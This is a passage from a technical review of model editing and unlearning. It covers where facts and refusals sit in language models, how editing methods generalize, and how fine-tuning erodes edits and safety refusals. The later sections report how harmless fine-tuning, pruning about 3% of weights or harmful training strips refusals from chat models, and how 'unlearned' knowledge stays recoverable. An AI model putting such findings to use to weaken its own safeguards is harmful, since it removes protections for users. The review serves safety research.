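The strongest evidence for localization comes from distinguishing the stages of recalling a fact. When a model reads an athlete's name, early and middle MLP layers add information about the athlete's sport to the model's internal state. Later parts extract that information to produce an answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that methods which measure only the effect on the final answer tend to select the extraction stage. An edit there would leave the sport in the internal state, so the model could still use it to answer a differently worded question.

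To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the state after each layer. They selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one experiment, they trained different parts of the models to forget which athletes play basketball. They then asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format that the training had not used. The table shows accuracy in percent:

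| Part trained | Basketball, original format | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Parts found by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Parts found by a faster form of patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

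The faster form of patching seemed to work perfectly until the question format changed. The choice of location clearly mattered, since both methods that traced effects on the output did much worse than training the lookup layers. They also did much worse than training the whole model, which came fairly close to training the lookup layers, so picking the wrong location was worse than not picking one at all.

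The lookup layers had a larger lead when the researchers assigned new sports to 16 or 64 athletes. In the multiple-choice test, the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often after edits to these layers than after edits to any other choice of weights. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. On this test, though, training the whole model or random parts was competitive with training the lookup layers.

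The random parts may have done badly on basketball because the learning rate wasn't tuned for them. Guo and colleagues tuned the rate separately for the lookup layers, the parts chosen by causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rate for the random parts. They note that the best rate depends heavily on which parts are trained.

Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but they don't think this is true of every localization method. The two studies reach different conclusions partly because Guo and colleagues use stricter tests. Editing almost any layer can change the answer to the original prompt, so a test on that prompt can't distinguish a good location from a bad one.

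Causal tracing can sometimes identify good layers to edit. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) used it to choose which layers to train when removing facts about invented people from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 84.0% of questions about the people it was meant to forget and 83.4% of questions about the people it was meant to remember. Training the seven MLP layers with the largest tracing effects reduced these figures to 50.0% and 76.8%. Training seven random MLP layers reduced both to 0.7%, so the model lost nearly all of its knowledge about both groups.

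Each condition was run only once, and the collapse with random layers is surprisingly severe. Ko and colleagues' method never trains the first two layers, and a random selection that included them might be destructive for that reason alone. Their test of attention is easier to interpret. Some attention layers also had strong tracing effects, but training them left intact 74.0% of the answers the model was meant to forget, so an important component can still be a poor place to edit.

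The best place to edit can also depend on how weights respond to training. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that the best targets for unlearning are the input weights of MLP neurons, whereas ROME edits their output weights. Changing a neuron's input weights can switch it off, and further training then can't easily restore the knowledge because gradient descent no longer updates an inactive neuron's weights.

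### When the location moves during training

Localization usually examines a model before training, but the parts that matter can change as the model learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this process in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. At each step of supervised fine-tuning, they searched for the circuit behind a task, meaning the set of components and connections that the task depends on. They measured how far it had moved by adding up the changes in each connection's effect on the output:

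$$\text{circuit distance}=\sum_{i,j}\left|I_{ij}^{\text{before}}-I_{ij}^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is the effect of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. Circuits changed substantially even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP layers.

The researchers then compared training only the 800 components in the original circuit with training 800 random components that had the same split between attention and MLP. Both did better than full fine-tuning on arithmetic, but the circuit's components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Restricting the training seems to have helped regardless of which components were trained.

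Results for unlearning depended on what the model had to forget. For hazardous biology knowledge, training the located components scored 73.6% on forgetting, compared with 71.6% for random components and 68.5% for full fine-tuning. Training the located components also preserved slightly more general ability than training random ones. For the skill of continuing repeated patterns in text, the forgetting scores were 95.5% for located components and 95.2% for random ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that localization looks more useful in research on facts because facts depend mainly on MLP layers, where circuits move less.

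They tested this explanation by fully fine-tuning the model, finding the circuit in the result, then returning to the original model and training only the components in that circuit. On arithmetic, this improved both the target task and general ability. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly repeated reinforcement learning, training only the weights that had changed the first time. In both cases the developer has to complete an ordinary training run to find out what to train, which removes much of the saving.

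Chen, Chen and colleagues found that training a larger circuit did work better than training random components. They take this as a sign that the smaller circuit left out components that become important later, but it may also have missed some that mattered from the beginning.

### Why facts and refusals may differ

The controls in safety training give localization more support than most of the tests on facts, but they don't show that the located neurons are the best ones to train. In the main comparisons of the three studies that included these controls, training random rows or neurons produced 22% to 79% of the improvement that came from training the located parts. The located parts nearly always did better, so locating them helped. But random selection is a weak baseline, and a different localization method might have found better neurons.

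Taken together, the studies support the claim that a part matters more often than the claim that it is the best place to edit:

| Study | Does the located part matter? | Does editing it work? | Is it the best place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Tracing suggests so | Yes, as it does at most layers | Tracing doesn't predict this |
| Wang and Veitch | A successful edit can't show this | Yes | No, many random heads work as well |
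| Lee, Hwang and colleagues | Yes, by design | Yes | No advantage found |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes, by design | Yes | Unclear without a random control |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Better than other places on new question formats |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | Yes, but this changes during training | Yes | Slightly better than random for knowledge, but not for skills |
| Random controls in safety training | Usually | Yes | Better than random |

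Facts and refusals may differ partly because the edits have different aims. To erase a fact, an edit has to block every route to it, which favours editing the lookup stage. Safety training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and only has to make the model refuse. Many parts of the network can contribute to refusal, which would explain why editing random neurons is so effective.

Location could matter more for keeping refusals specific. To make the cleaning-products assistant refuse gas recipes but still answer first-aid questions, an edit must be in a layer whose input already distinguishes the two, which is less likely in an early layer. The random rows in Safety Circuit Alignment were spread over many layers, so some of them probably received this information. That could explain why they caused little over-refusal even if location matters. A better test would be to train equal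 numbers of neurons in early, middle and late layers and compare how the resulting models answer closely matched harmful and harmless requests.

The location of refusals may also go out of date sooner. Zhao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found that many of the parts important for safety are in attention, where Chen, Chen and colleagues saw circuits move most. This last group didn't study refusals, so it isn't known whether safety circuits move as much as the ones they followed.

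## Whether edits generalize beyond the cases they were made for

Developers make an edit from a few examples, but they want it to work wherever the new fact or behaviour applies. Those situations form a rough ladder, from text close to the examples to text that hardly resembles them:

| Step | Edited fact: the Space Needle is in Paris | Edited refusal: no recipes for poisonous gas |
|---|---|---|
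| Rewording | "Which city is home to the Space Needle?" | The assistant refuses the same request in other words |
| Free conversation | The model still places it in Paris after several paragraphs about sightseeing | The assistant refuses late in a long chat about cleaning, and doesn't apologize and then give the recipe anyway |
| Logical consequences | Visitors to the Space Needle pay in euros | The assistant won't correct a recipe that the user has half written |
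| Other languages | The model gives the same answer in Spanish | The assistant refuses in Spanish |
| New kinds of request | A travel plan for the Space Needle starts with a flight to Paris | The assistant refuses similar requests about garden or swimming-pool chemicals |

The order of difficulty is approximate, since a model that translates well may do better on a Spanish prompt than on an English prompt about a consequence of the edit. zsRE and CounterFact, the usual tests for ROME and its successors, mostly check whether an edit generalizes to reworded prompts. Studies of refusal often add new attack prompts, and a few try other languages.

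### How tests supplied part of the answer

Even the scores for the edited statement can be misleading. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, point out that many tests of factual edits use "teacher forcing", which gives the model the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one.

Some tests of edits score each token of the answer after giving the model the correct tokens that come before it. Suppose an edit should make a model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, and each name is one token. If the model starts with "Albert", the test marks that token wrong but still gives the model "Wilhelm" before it predicts the next one. With that help, the model may well produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen" and score two-thirds. These tests also stop at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have written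 afterwards doesn't affect its score.

Yang, Sun and colleagues tested edits more realistically by putting an instruction before the question, letting the model write until it stopped, and having another language model judge the answer. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Averaged over six editing methods and three models, success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% under the usual test to 38.9% under the realistic one. Success under the realistic test also fell on two existing benchmarks, to 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions explain only a small part of the drop.

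The average hides large differences between methods. These are the QAEdit results for Llama-3-8B, in percent:

| Method | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Paraphrase, usual test | Paraphrase, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 98.8 | 57.6 |
| ROME, corrected version | 98.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 88.6 | 56.6 |
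| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 87.6 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 10.3 |

Much of the drop in the average comes from WISE and GRACE, which store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged. ROME and MEMIT lost about a third of their apparent success.

The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 of the questions. When the model had to continue from its own tokens instead of the correct ones, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1%. The score fell more, from 78.3% to 55.6%, when the model could write past the length of the correct answer. Some models repeated the right name over and over, and others added something false. One gave the new answer "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

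Part of the drop reflects a failure to stop after the answer. A model that keeps repeating Röntgen's name has in some sense learned the edit, although users would still notice the repetition. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success in the realistic test was only about 10%. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%.

Most refusal tests avoid this problem because a judge reads a whole answer that the model wrote on its own. Tests of values are more prone to it. CounterMoral scores the word that completes a sentence, and several sycophancy tests only compare the probabilities of two options.

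### Consequences of an edited fact

If an edit moves a footballer to a new team, the model should also change its answer about the player's league, but not about the player's nationality. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured in GPT-J both whether related facts changed when they should and whether other facts stayed the same. On average across five editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did. But 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

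AlphaEdit is designed to protect stored facts. It updated more of the related facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but it also damaged more of the other facts about the same person (71.2% against 65.9%), so its protection evidently doesn't extend to them. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, damaged the fewest, at 54.5%.

A short calculation shows why the two kinds of ripple are hard to separate. Suppose the edited matrix $\hat W$ has to turn the keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ into the values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Then $v_1 - v_2 = \hat W(k_1 - k_2)$, and so

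$$\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert \le \lVert \hat W\rVert\,\lVert k_1 - k_2\rVert$$

where $\lVert \hat W\rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. When two keys are close together, the matrix can give them very different outputs only by stretching strongly in that direction, which tends to disturb other facts. ROME is the extreme case, because two questions that begin with the same player's name have identical keys.

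Huang, Liu and colleagues generalize this inequality to groups of facts. Their method chooses the target values for related facts together, and cancels the edit if those targets fail a check. They report that it improved both kinds of score by at least 7.0%.

Ye and colleagues make a more basic objection to expecting an edit to change related facts too. Many different settings of the weights make a model say "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in", and they can give different answers to everything else. The example used for the edit doesn't determine which setting is right about the local currency or the architect, so the model's answers to those questions depend on the editing method.

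An edit meant to make a model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is can instead make it favour "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up, because both rules fit the edit equally well. When researchers asked MEMIT-edited models a different question about the edited subject, the models ranked the inserted answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. ROME had the same fault to a lesser degree.

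The same edits did much better in ordinary chat. Ye and colleagues asked the edited models questions that need two facts, such as which currency a visitor to the Space Needle should bring. A second model scored the answers for agreement with the new fact, from 0 to 100, and its scores were close to human ratings:

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
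| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

A model that reasons step by step can work out consequences that the edit didn't contain. For example, it can write down that the Space Needle is in Paris, then use what it already knows about France. The ROME-edited Qwen reasoned this way on 81.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Most of its answers got either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%).

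This is good evidence that modern chat models can reason with an edited fact, but every question in this test needed the new fact. A model that mentions Paris whenever the Space Needle comes up has an advantage on such questions, so it could score high here and still overfit as in the other test. Asking the same models in chat who designed the Space Needle would show whether step-by-step answers also correct the overfitting.

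### New attacks, languages and kinds of harm

Refusal edits have to work on requests from people who are trying to get around them. DINM's edits raised the share of safe answers by about as much on new attack prompts as on new questions, although Llama-2 remained much less safe against the attack prompts. SN-Tune, trained only on refusals of harmful questions, also reduced harmful answers to automated attacks. Targeted Neuron Tuning found that several kinds of attack exploit some of the same neurons, which may explain such results.

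The evidence on whether edits generalize across languages is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues describe safety neurons as specific to a language, which suggests that an edit to the neurons for English could miss requests in Thai or Swahili. In *One Anchor for All*, which uses neurons shared between languages, training on English alone also reduced harmful answers in other languages. Sparse Weight Editing needs translated prompts, so it doesn't show that an edit made only in English works in other languages. An average over many languages can also hide a failure in one of them.

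Tests on new kinds of harm are the weakest part of this evidence. DINM's main scores are averages across SafeEdit's nine categories of harmful question, and the main scores for NeST, SN-Tune and Safety Circuit Alignment are also averages over mixed collections. These averages show that the edits work on requests that weren't in the training data, but not whether an edit made from questions about weapons would affect questions about fraud. To find out, researchers could leave one SafeEdit category out of the edit, test on that category alone, and repeat this for all nine.

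Such a test would not necessarily succeed. In work on sycophancy, pinpoint tuning taught a model to stand by correct answers but left it almost as likely as before to echo users' political opinions.

HarmBench, XSTest and SafeEdit consist of single requests, so they don't test long conversations either. The company with the cleaning-products assistant would need its own test in which a user asks about mould, then ventilation, then which fumes are worst, before asking for the recipe.

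### Whether the knowledge is still there

An edit could pass all these tests and still leave the old knowledge in the network. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. In the first, behavioural suppression, the model no longer gives the answer to normal prompts but may still hold the knowledge. In the second, training weakens the knowledge inside the network without eliminating it. In the third, true forgetting, the model must behave like one that never saw the data.

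In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* that researchers tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When they had to choose A, B, C or D, some of the models were right only about 25% of the time, as if they were guessing. The researchers also removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

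When asked a harmless question, such as which port encrypted web traffic normally uses, an unlearned model might give each of the four answer letters a probability of 25% but still assign a higher probability to the text "443" than to "21", "25" or "80". The model would then appear to have forgotten the answer on the letter test but not on the comparison of texts.

The second measure also has a weakness, since an answer can rank first just because its wording fits the question. Counting only questions that the model used to get right doesn't solve this, because a disproportionate number of them will be easy to guess from their wording. Running the same comparison on a model that never learned about cybersecurity would show how much guessing contributes. A low score in the other nine models doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either, because they might retain it in a form this measure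 misses.

The study also found two main patterns inside the models. In some, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts later computation, and the methods that looked most successful on the letter test produced this pattern. In others, the model seems to compute the answer partway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it. The study didn't test the small edits used in most research on refusals, so its results apply to those edits only indirectly.

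Other studies reached similar conclusions. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) describe a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but altered questions suggested otherwise. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) analyses models' internal states and finds that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes small networks trained to stop reporting one attribute of an input while still reporting the others, and finds that a very weak output doesn't imply that the network has lost the attribute.

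*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $H$ the model's internal state and $Y$ its output. Because the model computes $Y$ from $H$, the output can't contain more information about $S$ than the state does:

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;H)$$

The inequality sets no upper limit on $I(S;H)$. Training can bring $I(S;Y)$ close to zero by changing only the last step, from state to output, while leaving $I(S;H)$ as large as it was.

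After an edit inserts a new fact, a model may repeat the fact without relying on it elsewhere. One alternative to a local edit is to fine-tune the full model on many invented documents written as if the fact were true. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a 2025 study found that this approach sometimes, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.

Whether suppression counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the edit. A company that has promised to delete someone's personal details needs them removed from the model. The cleaning-products assistant must retain the information about which products give off poisonous gas when mixed, so that it can warn people to keep them apart. Its refusals therefore have to suppress the use of that information to make the gas, and a request that the edit fails to cover, whatever its wording or language, can still get a correct recipe.

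## Whether edits survive further training

If the company with the cleaning-products assistant fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations, nothing in that training rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests for gas recipes. The training can therefore undo the edit even if the company doesn't intend it to.

### How unrelated training weakens an edit

ROME adds the matrix $\Lambda u^T$ to one layer, where $u = C^{-1}k_*$. Suppose that later training adds a further change $\delta$ to the same matrix and also shifts the layer's input from $k_*$ to $k'$. The layer's output is then

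$$(W + \Lambda u^T + \delta)\,k' = Wk' + \Lambda\,(u^T k') + \delta k'$$

The last term comes from changes to the edited weights themselves. The middle term shows that an edit can weaken even if the edited matrix stays frozen, because training the earlier layers changes $k'$. In the two-dimensional example, $u$ was $(2/3, -1/3)$ and the edited key was $(1,0)$. If earlier layers shift that key to $(0.8, 0.4)$, its overlap with $u$ falls from 2/3 to 0.4, and the edit keeps only 60% of its strength. Training can also strengthen the later layers' contribution to a different answer.

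### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, inserted facts with several editing methods, then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. These are the success rates on zsRE for 1,000 edits, in percent:

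| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

On average across these models and sets of 100 to 10,000 edits, full fine-tuning cut the edits' success rate by 38%, and the two low-rank methods cut it by 29% to 30%. But which method lowered it more depended on the model, and in GPT-J, LoRA lowered it more than full fine-tuning in every zsRE test.

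The losses in Llama-2 may partly reflect general damage. On CounterFact, the unedited Llama-2 preferred the new answer to the old one in 20% of cases. After editing and full fine-tuning, it usually did so in about 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that had returned to the old facts would have scored about 20%, so this one seems to have lost both the old facts and the new ones.

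AlphaEdit's edits were especially vulnerable to fine-tuning. With 100 edits to Llama-2, LoRA fine-tuning reduced AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10. With 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success rate again fell more than MEMIT's but remained slightly higher, because it had started much higher.

AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that stored facts barely use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite these directions because they don't affect the fine-tuning loss. That explanation is incomplete, because the gradient for a matrix is built from the inputs the matrix receives. Under plain gradient descent, text that never uses a direction therefore doesn't change how the matrix responds to it. The fine-tuning text may have used directions that were missing from AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample, or changes in earlier layers may have altered the matrix's inputs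 (its keys).

How well edits survive also depends on the content of the later training. For 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the success rate was 89.9% after DoRA training on common-sense questions and 75.6% after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Some failed edits began to work after fine-tuning. One edit was supposed to make a model say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The edited model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that edits made together can block each other, so erasing one lets another take effect. Training on question answering might also have taught the model to name a language when asked for one.

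The paper's counts of individual lost edits are less reliable. In one CounterFact test, overall success fell from 99.1% to 94.5%, so at most 5.5% of the edits can have failed afterwards, but the paper reports that 21% of the successful edits were lost.

### Why facts from pretraining last longer

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts a model had learned in pretraining. They chose facts that the model knew with some confidence, changed 50 of them and kept another 100 for comparison. They also removed fine-tuning text that shared significant words with these facts. Every edit worked at first. After supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B, the model still gave these shares of the expected answers, in percent:

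| Editing method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN, a second network that calculates weight changes | 81.5 | 81.7 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly a fifth of MALMEN's edits but hardly changed the score for pretrained facts, which had already fallen from 100% to about 80% during editing. The similar scores after fine-tuning therefore don't show that the edits are as durable as pretrained facts.

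Further training can remove an edited fact without restoring the original, even when the edited model gave the new fact a high probability. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After two passes of training on web text, its most probable answer was Intel. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar result when an edit changed an artist's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia and fine-tuning then changed it to London.

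Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because the model learned them from many different sentences and stores them across many layers. An edit usually relies on one sentence pattern and a few layers. But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation. In GPT-2 XL, MALMEN and MEMIT each edited six layers, yet MALMEN's edits lasted best overall and MEMIT's lasted even less well than ROME's. MALMEN edited the last layers, while MEMIT edited early ones.

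The format of the later training also affected how well edits survived. ROME's edits survived best when that training consisted of short factual statements like those used for the edits. They survived poorly after training on web text, film-review classification or general instructions.

Freezing part of the network helped edits survive further training. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Wen and Zhang edited an early layer and then trained only the layers after the fortieth, which kept both the edited matrix and its input fixed. The edited facts then lasted about as well as the pretrained ones. When they instead trained five neighbouring layers at a time, the edits degraded most if those layers were centred on the edited one. Freezing so much of the network makes it harder for the model to learn anything new, and it becomes impractical when edits occupy many layers.

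Cheng and colleagues report the opposite, that training only the unedited layers erases more edits than training every layer. But their comparison seems to use the wrong figures. It lists success rates of 98.0% and 90.6% for Llama-2 after training every layer, which are the same figures the paper's main results give for GPT-2 XL. The main results for Llama-2 with DoRA are 61.0% for 100 edits and 56.9% for 1,000. Training only the unedited layers left 72.0% and 60.3%, so it probably preserved slightly more edits, which would agree with Wen and Zhang's results.

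### Freezing the parts that refusal depends on

Freezing is an obvious defence for refusals as well. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance for refusing harmful requests. They froze the highest-ranked weights and fine-tuned the rest on a few examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The resulting attack success rates, in percent, were:

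| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped when the model was trained on ten further examples. With 50 or 100 examples, freezing even two-thirds of the weights made little difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training creates new routes around the frozen weights.

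Li and Kim (2024) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that safety training mainly teaches a model to decide between fulfilling a request and refusing it, a decision simple enough to depend on few neurons. They measured how much each neuron in the attention and MLP layers mattered for safety and for general usefulness. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of neurons mattered only for safety, while most mattered for both.

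They then fine-tuned models on all 52,000 Alpaca examples or on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. In one version they froze the safety-only neurons and a small share of the mixed ones, about 7.5% of the network in Llama-2. In another they froze all the neurons in both groups. To save computation, they froze neurons only in the first 12 layers of Llama-3. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests:

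| Model | Training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Smaller set frozen | Larger set frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 2.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| | Dolly | 2.4 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 5.8 | 60.0 | 51.8 | 42.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 45.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 67.8 |

Freezing the smaller set prevented about two-fifths of the increase in Llama-2, less in Mistral, and least in Llama-3. This protection was real but fell well short of keeping the models as safe as they were.

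The two studies' results on freezing conflict less than they appear to, because training without freezing did much less damage in Li and Kim's experiment, which left less for freezing to prevent. Both studies tested Llama-2 on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful. Without freezing, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 94% in Wei and colleagues' experiment, while training on the full dataset raised it to only 5.3% in Li and Kim's. The amount of data can't explain this gap, since Li and Kim used more than 500 times as much. The size of the training steps, the number of passes through the data or the format of the prompts may explain it.

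Li and Kim instead credit their choice of whole neurons over individual weights. This choice could matter because freezing scattered weights leaves the rest of each neuron free to change. Testing this would require freezing both kinds of selection in the same training run.

Both studies used harmless training data, although they describe the training as an attack. Freezing the neurons would probably protect less well against someone who deliberately trained the model to answer dangerous requests, because that training would reward changes that bypass the frozen neurons.

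### Safety and usefulness share directions

A developer could also leave every weight free to change and afterwards remove the harmful part of the change. Some defences assume that safety training altered the weights mainly along a few directions that have little to do with other abilities. If $U$ contains those directions as perpendicular columns of length 1, and $\Delta$ is the change from later fine-tuning, the defence keeps only

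$$\Delta_{\text{kept}} = (I - UU^T)\,\Delta$$

which is the part of $\Delta$ outside those directions.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with up to seven billion weights, on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. They then removed the main directions of the earlier safety training from the resulting weight changes. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, with a smaller loss of mathematical ability.

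In a comparison of weight changes from different kinds of training, the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with the reverse of those from the original safety training. If safety had its own directions in weight space, harmful training should mostly reverse the changes that safety training had made. The directions that safety training changes most seem to be ones that strongly affect many behaviours.

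These results are evidence against filters that use fixed directions, although the main experiments used only mathematics as the useful task. They are compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that disabling about 3% of the weights removed most refusals and largely preserved general ability. Refusal can depend on a small set of weights that ordinary training also changes, and in that case further training would easily weaken it.

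### How a hundred harmless examples can stop refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues traced this loss through the network in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for a version with extra safety training rose from zero to 59.6%.

Guo, Chen and colleagues found that training examples whose gradients conflict with safety made the damage to safety from fine-tuning worse but were not necessary for it. When they fine-tuned on the 100 examples with the least conflict, as selected by each of two methods, the attack success rate still reached 52.7% and 66.7%. The common explanation that a few unusual, conflicting examples cause the damage therefore cannot fully account for it.

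To find where refusal had become fragile, the researchers measured how strongly small weight changes affect it. For each block of weights they calculated

$$A = \lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^T\right)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing request $i$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. A large $A$ means that a small step in the most sensitive direction can greatly change the chance of a refusal. After fine-tuning, $A$ was 11.2 times as large in the last layer's down-projection. For answers to science questions, the corresponding increase was only 1.2-fold.

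The lost refusals may have caused some of this rise, rather than resulted from it. The gradient of a log-probability tends to be small when a model is almost certain to refuse, and it grows once the model becomes less certain.

The researchers also converted the state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens and compared tokens that begin a refusal with tokens that begin a helpful answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for answering grew earlier and became stronger. The model seems to have kept much of what it needed to refuse, but the signal for answering outweighed it.

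When Guo, Chen and colleagues copied the safer model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model, they restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals. They take this as evidence that the last layer controls the switch from refusing to answering. But that state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would have this effect wherever the damage was.

The return of refusals after retraining or prefilling is better evidence that refusal was suppressed rather than erased. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. In the version with extra safety training, forcing every answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. The researchers tested the retrained models' general knowledge and reasoning but not whether they refused too often, which training on refusals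 alone can cause.

LoRA protected refusals at first, but less so as the training data grew. In the original Llama model, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. This may matter more in practice than the collapse under full fine-tuning, because a company would probably notice that full fine-tuning had damaged the whole model. Full fine-tuning reduced the MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA model still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples, so ordinary tests would give little sign that it had become unsafe.

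### Protecting and repairing refusals

RSN-Tune, a more robust version of SN-Tune, tunes only the safety neurons that are not also "foundation neurons". The model needs foundation neurons for ordinary text, so later training is likely to change them.

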